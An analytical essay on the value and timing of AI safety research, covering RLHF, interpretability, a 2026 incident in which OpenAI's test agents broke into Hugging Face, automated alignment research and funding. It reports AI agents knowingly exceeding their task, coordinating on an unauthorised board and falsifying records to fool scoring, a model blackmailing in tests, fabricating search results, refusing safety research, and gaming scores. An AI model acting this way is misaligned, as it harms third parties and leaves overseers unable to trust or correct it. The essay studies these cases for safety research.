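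Gross and Sampat also suggest preparing to switch quickly instead of trying to guess the field. One of OSRD's first acts was to compile a roster of possible contractors by subject, so that it could place contracts quickly. In 2020 the NIH was slower to change direction, partly because it relies on scientists to propose projects and on other scientists to review them. Gross and Sampat propose emergency grant procedures at existing agencies, or a standby agency that a government could activate in a crisis. Either would cost little to maintain and would be useful in almost any emergency. But a standby agency can only hire from the existing pool of researchers, and those from distant subjects will probably face the pivot penalty.

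## What early AI safety research has been used for so far

AI safety research has a much shorter record than medicine. This section covers learning from human preferences, interpretability, adversarial robustness and the mathematical theory of agents. Developers often judge how well their own safety tools work, which makes the record less reliable. Nearly all the researchers had risks from AI in mind, so in Stokes's terms most of this is use-inspired research, and it can't show what Bush's free inquiry would have produced. The questions from the medical cases still apply: what the researchers were aiming at, who paid, how long a use took to appear, and whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems, and the incident provides a small test of which methods help once something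 has gone wrong.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries things and receives a numerical reward when it does well. This suits a game with a score, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and several colleagues published a way to learn the reward from people's judgements. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has three steps:

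1. People look at pairs of outputs from the system and choose the better one.
2. Researchers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices.
3. They train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each output a score *r*. Its predicted chance that a person will prefer output A to output B is usually

*P* = *e*^(*r*_A) / (*e*^(*r*_A) + *e*^(*r*_B))

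If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match what people chose. Nobody has to define a good answer, but the system learns to produce answers that people judge to be good, and those judgements can be wrong.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety work from the start. He wanted to find ways to supervise systems whose actions people can't easily evaluate, and thought researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could try harder ones. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. OpenAI paid for the work by employing him and several of the others who worked on it.

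He had planned to have a version for language models, the systems behind chatbots, by the first half of 2018, but says he was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly with RLHF, appeared in late 2022, about five years after the original paper. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. RLHF is the most widely used product of AI safety research so far.

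Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", so his work made it happen earlier. People still dispute whether that was good, because a method that makes AI do what people want also makes the AI easier to sell.

### Whether it hastened dangerous AI

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that the chat interface and easy access mattered more. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training the model to imitate good sample conversations.

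The evidence on how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models is poor. OpenAI trained one model on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, then trained its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter tried the older model several times and found ChatGPT far better at conversation. However, OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data between the two models, which makes this comparison as hard to interpret as the one between CureVac's vaccine and its rivals.

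The critic's other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies. The critic believed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and ended up with an unsellable product, but this belief relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Other commenters pointed to Character.AI, a popular service that seemed to rely mostly on prompts and sample dialogue, though its models might have used RLHF too.

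The two sides disagreed more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AI as capable as people would arrive one to four weeks later, and that his own work at OpenAI had brought such AI forward by a few days. The critic thought the $10 billion would do perhaps three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards such systems, and also worried about a race between companies. All of these figures are guesses, and Christiano was assessing his own career.

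The critic also argued that if RLHF was inevitable, inventing it early did no good, and if it wasn't, inventing it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened anyway. He was right, but this applies equally to the benefits and the harms, so supporters can't count the benefits as permanent while dismissing the harms as inevitable. If his work brought RLHF forward by two years, it added two years of practice with a basic safety method and two years of better commercial chatbots.

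Christiano argues that RLHF research has been beneficial because later proposals for supervising AI use the same components, and because researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it. He concedes that further work on RLHF isn't automatically good for safety. The benefits are harder to measure than the number of ChatGPT users, but reward models are still in use. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI planned to use "alignment reward models" more widely to discourage unsafe behaviour during training.

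A more general objection is that safety research can lead a company to release a dangerous system. Suppose a developer has a new system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer would bear only a small part of the damage, so it will accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, which is more than the public would accept. Because 20 per cent is above that limit, it keeps the system in the laboratory. If safety research reduces the risk to 2 per cent, the developer releases the system, and the risk to the world rises from roughly zero to 2 per cent. But if a competitor would have released a similar system at 20 per cent, the same research reduces the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

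This resembles Arrow's point about fire insurance. The worst case is research that fixes the everyday failures that put customers off but not the catastrophic ones, because the system then looks safer than it is. Christiano thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would be more painful. He also expected that holding back methods for making AI do what people want would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make later progress faster and more abrupt. His argument is persuasive for ordinary products but less so for systems that developers would otherwise have withheld, and it is hard to know in advance which systems those are.

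### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. It is closer to undirected research than RLHF is, because some early work came from people curious about what image-recognition networks had learned. Other researchers wanted to debug their networks, so part of the field would probably have developed without any concern about safety.

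Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since funded much of this research and used it in its own audits. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with the model recognising that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. It therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone. Anthropic still judged the model safe enough to release. The company was examining its own product with its own tool, and outsiders couldn't easily repeat the work.

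Simpler methods have explained many other puzzling results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on a discussion site for safety researchers, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory stories about Anthropic and made up different results to show the user, which looked like deception. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had treated the stories as a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants to manipulate an AI system, and that it had been trained to ignore such text.

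The post calls this kind of investigation *model forensics*. Investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change parts of the situation to see which parts matter. Neither step requires looking inside the network. In one test, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed an instruction telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

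According to the post, interpretability offers the closest existing techniques for this work, but researchers have mostly developed them on a single step of computation or a single piece of reasoning, not on agents that take many actions in a row. Interpretability may be most valuable as a backup. Model forensics investigators use a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, but future models may reason in a form that people can't read. Investigators would then need another source of hypotheses, and interpretability is an obvious candidate.

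### Adversarial robustness

An AI system is *adversarially robust* if it keeps working when somebody deliberately tries to mislead it. In the standard example of an attack, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice make a network mistake one object for another. Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks and defences in little more than a decade, many of them about changes of this kind.

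Developers protect chatbots and agents in rather different ways. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, instructions for the agent to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. None of these derives directly from a defence for photographs. The research has probably contributed more through general practices, such as training a system on attacks and testing a defence by trying hard to break it.

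Developers use adversarial training, as the Claude Opus 4.5 case shows, but it has side effects. The training that protected the model from planted text also made it appear deceptive in a test. A model that is more suspicious of attackers can also be less useful to the people checking it. In other tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with safety research. Anthropic looked into similar refusals and concluded that the model might have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

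Thousands of papers and only a few safeguards don't by themselves make the field a failure. Only one of the 101 promising medical findings was in extensive use two decades later, and a few good safeguards could be very valuable. But nobody seems to have traced the safeguards to their origins, as Project Hindsight did for weapons, so we can't say which papers mattered or how many would have been enough. The problems have also changed. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would train agents to resist manipulation through messages from unverified sources, including other agents, a problem that has little to do with altered photographs.

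### The mathematical theory of agents

In more abstract work, often called *agent foundations*, some researchers study what they can prove about a system that pursues goals, whatever its design. For example, they study how such a system should reason about a world that includes itself, and whether it could have goals and still let people correct it.

Supporters argue that results of this kind would still apply if future AI worked quite differently from today's models. They also think companies will neglect this work, as Nelson argued they neglect basic research in general, so a donor's money makes more difference here than in research companies would fund anyway. If making advanced AI safe requires a new understanding of goals and decisions, testing current models may never provide it, just as a search for smaller amplifiers wouldn't have produced quantum mechanics.

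Christiano, one of the critics, wrote that much of the older research on aligning AI with human wishes covered parts of the problem that RLHF had solved, but not the important ways RLHF fails. Some of it would have been needed only if learning from people had required impractical amounts of feedback. He also thought some theorists dismissed practical proposals as too complicated because they had little experience making things work. He was defending a rival approach, but RLHF did turn out to need a manageable amount of feedback.

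In early 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, for years the best-known center for agent-foundations research, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its agent-foundations team left that year. Its leaders changed priorities because they thought research on making advanced AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, not because they had concluded that the theory was worthless.

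Agent foundations has no well-known use in a deployed system. It could still be valuable as an option, but if the institute was right about the timing, even a sound theory would be finished only after the emergency. People who expect advanced AI much later have less reason to give up on the research.

### What investigators used in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, published another report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,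 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Safety research had little to do with discovering the incident. Ordinary security software raised an alert on 27 June about earlier activity. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that the run could continue. Another alert followed on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched details stolen in the attack.

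Safety methods helped much more in explaining what had happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also had the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

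The reasoning showed that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. The post on model forensics calls harmful behaviour *misalignment* if the system knew it was acting against its user's wishes, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. By that definition this was misalignment, but investigators could hardly have established that from a list of the agents' actions alone.

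The agents' reasoning is also evidence about their motive. OpenAI reported that they were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. For 198 of the 898 tasks, OpenAI had never seen any model succeed, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing the impossible tasks would have done more to prevent the attack than storing the answers more securely.

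OpenAI applied the same method on a larger scale, reviewing the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. It also built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that customers get could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and the outside investigators didn't check this result.

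Developers train models to reason in words mainly because it makes them better at hard problems. This written reasoning, the most useful source of evidence in July, was therefore largely a by-product of capabilities research. RLHF, by contrast, was safety research that improved a product. A funder who supports only work labeled as safety research could miss tools like written reasoning.

Many of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. This early use of automated safety research made the investigation possible in the time available, but the analysis was not very dependable. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They also ran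 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

### What was missing

| What investigators or staff lacked | Did a method exist? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning during tests | Yes | OpenAI had used it mainly on internal coding work |
| Rules for reporting and acting on signs of misalignment | Partly | OpenAI's incident plan had no specific protocol for it |
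| New experiments on the main model | Yes | OpenAI had shut the model down |
| A full account of how training caused the behaviour | Partly | It was outside the independent investigation's scope |
| Reliable AI analysts | No | Current models make too many errors of judgement |

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened, but it suggests that the method was good enough and wasn't running in the right place. One of OpenAI's teams had also noticed agents using a message board around 26 May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this missed warning its main finding. As with the American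 COVID-19 tests, the delay was due more to organisation than to missing science.

Shutting down the main model was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most informative experiments. OpenAI stopped using the model on 25 July and agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So the investigators couldn't repeat the incident with different instructions, as researchers had done with the blackmail test, or use interpretability to study the model's internal activity as it worked. OpenAI still had the model in restricted storage, so a developer could plan in advance for investigators to run such a model in a secure place.

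The records also didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the automated scoring. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Investigators will need records that agents can't alter, and producing these is a fairly ordinary problem in computer security.

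OpenAI also limited what the outsiders could examine. It set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May. Nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and independence as the agency that investigates American air crashes.

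Even with better access, some of the necessary methods would still need research. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data and run *ablation tests*, in which they train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI's review found that harmful behaviour had increased during training, but only a test like this could show which examples had caused it. Retraining a large model many times would be extremely expensive, so cheaper ways of tracing behaviour to its causes would be worth developing before the next incident.

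## How long AI safety research takes, and how long there may be

Whether better methods can be ready before the next incident depends on how long they take to develop and when the incident comes. Past lags give some idea of the development time. Forecasts of AI progress give a much rougher idea of the date, and published forecasts differ by decades.

### From result to use

Each lag in the table starts when researchers first reported a result. For the medical cases and RLHF, it ends when the result first helped large numbers of people. The methods in the last two rows are so new that their lags end with an experiment instead. In that experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents used both methods to correct faults in small language models. The last column adds each lag to 2026.

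| Result | Start | End | Lag | Ready if begun in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | 1960, the Cambridge meeting | 2020, COVID-19 vaccines | 60 years | 2086 |
| *Thermus aquaticus* | 1969, published description | 1987, PCR kits | 18 years | 2044 |
| Penicillin | 1929, Fleming's report | 1944, supplies for D-Day | 15 years | 2041 |
| Modified mRNA | 2005, Karikó and Weissman's paper | 2020, COVID-19 vaccines | 15 years | 2041 |
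| Prefusion shape of the RSV protein | 2013, identification | 2020, COVID-19 vaccines | 7 years | 2033 |
| RLHF | 2017, first paper | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years | 2031 |
| Training a model on examples of not giving in to a user's false beliefs | 2023, published method | 2026, experiment only | 3 years | 2029 |
| Editing the part of a model's internal activity that controls refusals | 2024, published method | 2026, experiment only | 2 years | 2028 |

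AI safety methods seem to reach use faster than medical discoveries, probably because a developer can try a new method in the next training run without building a factory or waiting for volunteers to fall ill. But the field is too young for any method to have taken 30 years to reach use, so the table can include only quick successes. Project Hindsight had the same problem because it looked back no further than 1945. The table omits agent foundations, which has no well-known use yet, and interpretability, which has no obvious starting date.

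### Forecasts of different things

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the shortest recent timelines. In September 2026, he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He had in mind agents about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, and thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be between March and September 2027, before anything in the table would be ready. He gave no probability for such an attack, which he thinks might be possible by then but which may never happen.

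Slower forecasts usually concern AI that roughly matches people in general ability. In an early-2010s survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of such AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. In 2015 eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared the chance that it would arrive within 20 years with the chance that it would arrive in the following 50. Their median answer implies about an 18 per cent chance of the earlier period, assuming it arrives in one of the two. All of these people answered well before ChatGPT, and some have probably changed their minds. If the survey's dates still hold, 14 to 24 years remain, which is enough for most of the lags in the table.

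The fast and slow forecasts are compatible. Agents that can break into computers, as some did in July, could cause an emergency long before AI can do everything a person can. A funder should therefore be careful about using a forecast of human-level AI as the deadline for safety research.

### Dividing the money when the date is uncertain

According to the option formula, each year of lag reduces the value of research more when an emergency is more likely in any given year. Undirected work makes more sense if the emergency is distant, because research has to mature quickly to help with a near one. It's less obvious what funders should do if they can't tell which to expect.

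Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and thinks an AI emergency will come in either 3 years or 20. Quick research will be ready in either case. Slow research will be ready only if the emergency comes in 20 years, but each unit of it will then be worth three units of quick research. The funder values the total at its square root, as in the earlier example with 100 researchers.

| Chance that the emergency comes in 3 years | Best share for slow research |
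|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 67 per cent or more | None |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the usual advice to fund some of both kinds of research holds only while the date is really in doubt. A funder who is fairly sure of an early date should drop slow research, even though it is worth three times as much when it arrives in time. If funders disagree about the date, each will back the research that suits their own forecast, so the world may end up with a mixture that none of them aimed for.

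### Starting early

There are two good reasons to start now, and they favour different kinds of research. The first is that some work can't be hurried. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared such work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. He called this *serial depth*. If avoiding a risk takes a long series of discoveries, adding more people at the end won't make up for a late start.

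For the coronavirus vaccines, researchers had to know the spike protein's prefusion shape before they could design a change to hold it in place. Ten times the money might have shortened each step, but researchers still couldn't have done all the steps at once.

Ord was less sure of serial depth than of anything else in his argument. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how much earlier research would need to begin. The wartime fission programme suggests that a determined government with almost unlimited money can get through even a long series of steps considerably faster. Nobody has shown how many steps AI safety needs.

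The other reason to start now is that only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will have the chance to work on AI that arrives in 2060, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same chance of success. An extra researcher is then worth roughly ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researchers as on one that will receive 1,000.

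He compared work on AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with work on AI arriving in the 50 years after that (*L*, for later):

value of *S* / value of *L* = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the chance that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work will be when it does, and *r* is the total work the problem will have received by then. His colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this calculation, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though they thought the early case much less likely.

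However, the estimates varied widely. Guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 reverses the answer. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more people later. This model multiplies the 0.22 by the ratio of past work on the two problems, which his colleagues estimated at 3. The result is 0.66, so by this model work on the later case is about 50% more valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the true value to lie between their results.

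If the other estimates stay the same, both models favour the early case once its probability reaches 25 per cent, so anyone who thinks AI is at least that likely to arrive within 20 years doesn't have to choose between the models. But Cotton-Barratt's argument supports starting on research that will be ready soon, so a funder can't use it to defend a 30-year programme. The argument from serial depth does support starting on research that will take longer.

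### Waiting until the systems exist

Ord also gives one of the best accounts of the case against starting early. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he called *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends a decade trying to make AI safe may find that they chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach. Other people might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

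In the meantime, he thought early work could go into deciding what to study, training people and persuading others to join, and that this might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He also accepted that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real and to make the subject respectable to other academics. This approach is close to Bush's plan for a reserve of scientists, and the pivot penalty limits both in the same way.

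Researchers had reason to fear that their work would be wasted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, people could spend years making neural networks safe and then find that advanced AI used an entirely different design. A large programme in the 1990s to make rule-based AI safe would probably have been little help with today's chatbots. So far neural networks have remained the dominant design, and RLHF, published in 2017, later worked on chatbots that didn't exist at the time, though the next method may not carry over as well.

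Amodei makes the same argument about more recent systems. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

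If Amodei is right, the case for waiting is weaker because waiting has already brought its benefits. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, and he advised doing specific research when the danger was closer. By his reasoning, someone who shares Amodei's forecast should be doing that research now. There is still good reason to concentrate on training people and keeping resources flexible if one expects AI to arrive in 2050 and work quite differently.

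### Leaving the research to AI

If AI can do safety research itself, past lags may be a poor guide to future ones. A funder might do better to save money now and buy a lot of automated research later. Chen and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea in August 2026, through a research programme at Anthropic.

They chose ten well-known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it in a small open model. Other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result with the others. They repeated this for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. The agents were not allowed to copy answers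 from a stronger model or train on test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If a model behaved well 60 per cent of the time and training raised this to 90 per cent, the method had closed three-quarters of the gap. They used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

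The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

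The comparison with people is much weaker. The researchers asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven faults these people worked on, the agents did better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents could improve their methods as they went. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

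On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six people's methods closed 20 per cent on average. But the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. Comparing the best methods is more informative, because people working as a group would presumably also have dropped their weaker ideas.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was aiming to improve results on the same kind of simulated conversation that the researchers used for the comparison, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many other faults. The early version had also received some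 safety training already.

The agents depended heavily on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on the 2023 technique in the table. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they tried this only once. If the effect is real, automation makes existing safety research more valuable, because turning it into something usable takes less work. But starting an agent from a human researcher's new idea made no clear difference over 30 runs.

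### Who checks the work

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which matters for preparedness. The agents could make progress because somebody had already noticed each fault and built tests for it, but an unforeseen failure has no test for them to improve against. Chen and colleagues list this as a problem for future research, along with faults that appear only during days of work and so take far longer to study.

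Writing for Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where experts disagree and human judgement is unreliable. Deciding whether a body of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe is a task of the second kind. Even AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

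People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the system being tested.

Many agents may also make the same mistake. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption hides the fault from all of them, the risk is at least 5 per cent, or at least 5,000 times as high. Someone who assumed the studies were independent would be far too confident, even if each study's stated uncertainty were correct.

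This concern applies to the August study. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and later looked for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, about 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But a monitor with the same training as the agents may share their blind spots, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal cheating so openly in their reasoning.

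Science usually recovers from errors because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for very powerful AI, because an error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system. Agents could still be used for well-defined faults, but the objection means that some research has to start before they are good enough to take over, especially research on how to check work that people can't judge directly and how to find faults that nobody has a test for yet.

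### Buying time by slowing AI down

A funder short of time could also try to slow AI development. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, without stopping development. He wanted outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted the time used for interpretability, more thorough testing and running the laboratories more carefully.

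A slowdown now would give researchers more time with models worth studying, which would partly resolve the conflict between starting early and waiting. But an extra year or two would by itself cover only the shortest lag in the table. It would help research already under way, or research that agents can speed up, much more than undirected work begun today.

The specific measures proposed so far would buy less than that. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

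| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting period applies to every small improvement. Lifland's group also wants a much longer slowdown, though that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of a short one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's other gesture, a six-week delay to training one new model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

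Two months does little for research with a five-year lag, but it is long enough to run about thirty consecutive 48-hour searches like those in the August study. Short delays therefore help most with well-defined faults, which automated research can already handle best, and least with the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Lifland thinks it will take more than a year or two to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. He wants many years of slowdown, which he thinks would need an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go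 well if everyone does their job. Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies, and he says a coordinated slowdown would let developers take more time without losing commercial advantage.

Governments were unenthusiastic at first. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. By the end of November, the White House had endorsed something like the outside evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Both could help people notice an emergency sooner, but neither limits how fast companies improve their models. A funder choosing research today can hope for extra years but would be unwise to rely on them.

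## Who funds AI safety research, and the case for an undirected share

Several funders already choose which AI safety research to fund without knowing how many years it has left to mature. Their published rules show roughly how much freedom researchers get.

### What the programmes pay for

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications and announced 60 grants, which works out at about £450,000 each.

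The institute set two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try to. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists more specific problems but invites other proposals that bear on the two questions. The winners include economists studying what an AI system should remember or forget, and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training more predictable. However, reviewers asked whether each proposal was "actionable", which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes as having tangible outputs and a route to use.

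The grants are short. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that most projects last 6 to 24 months, and that those the institute funds directly last only 4 to 6. Researchers normally receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones. One applicant complained that projects had to start so soon after the funding decision that there was no time to recruit.

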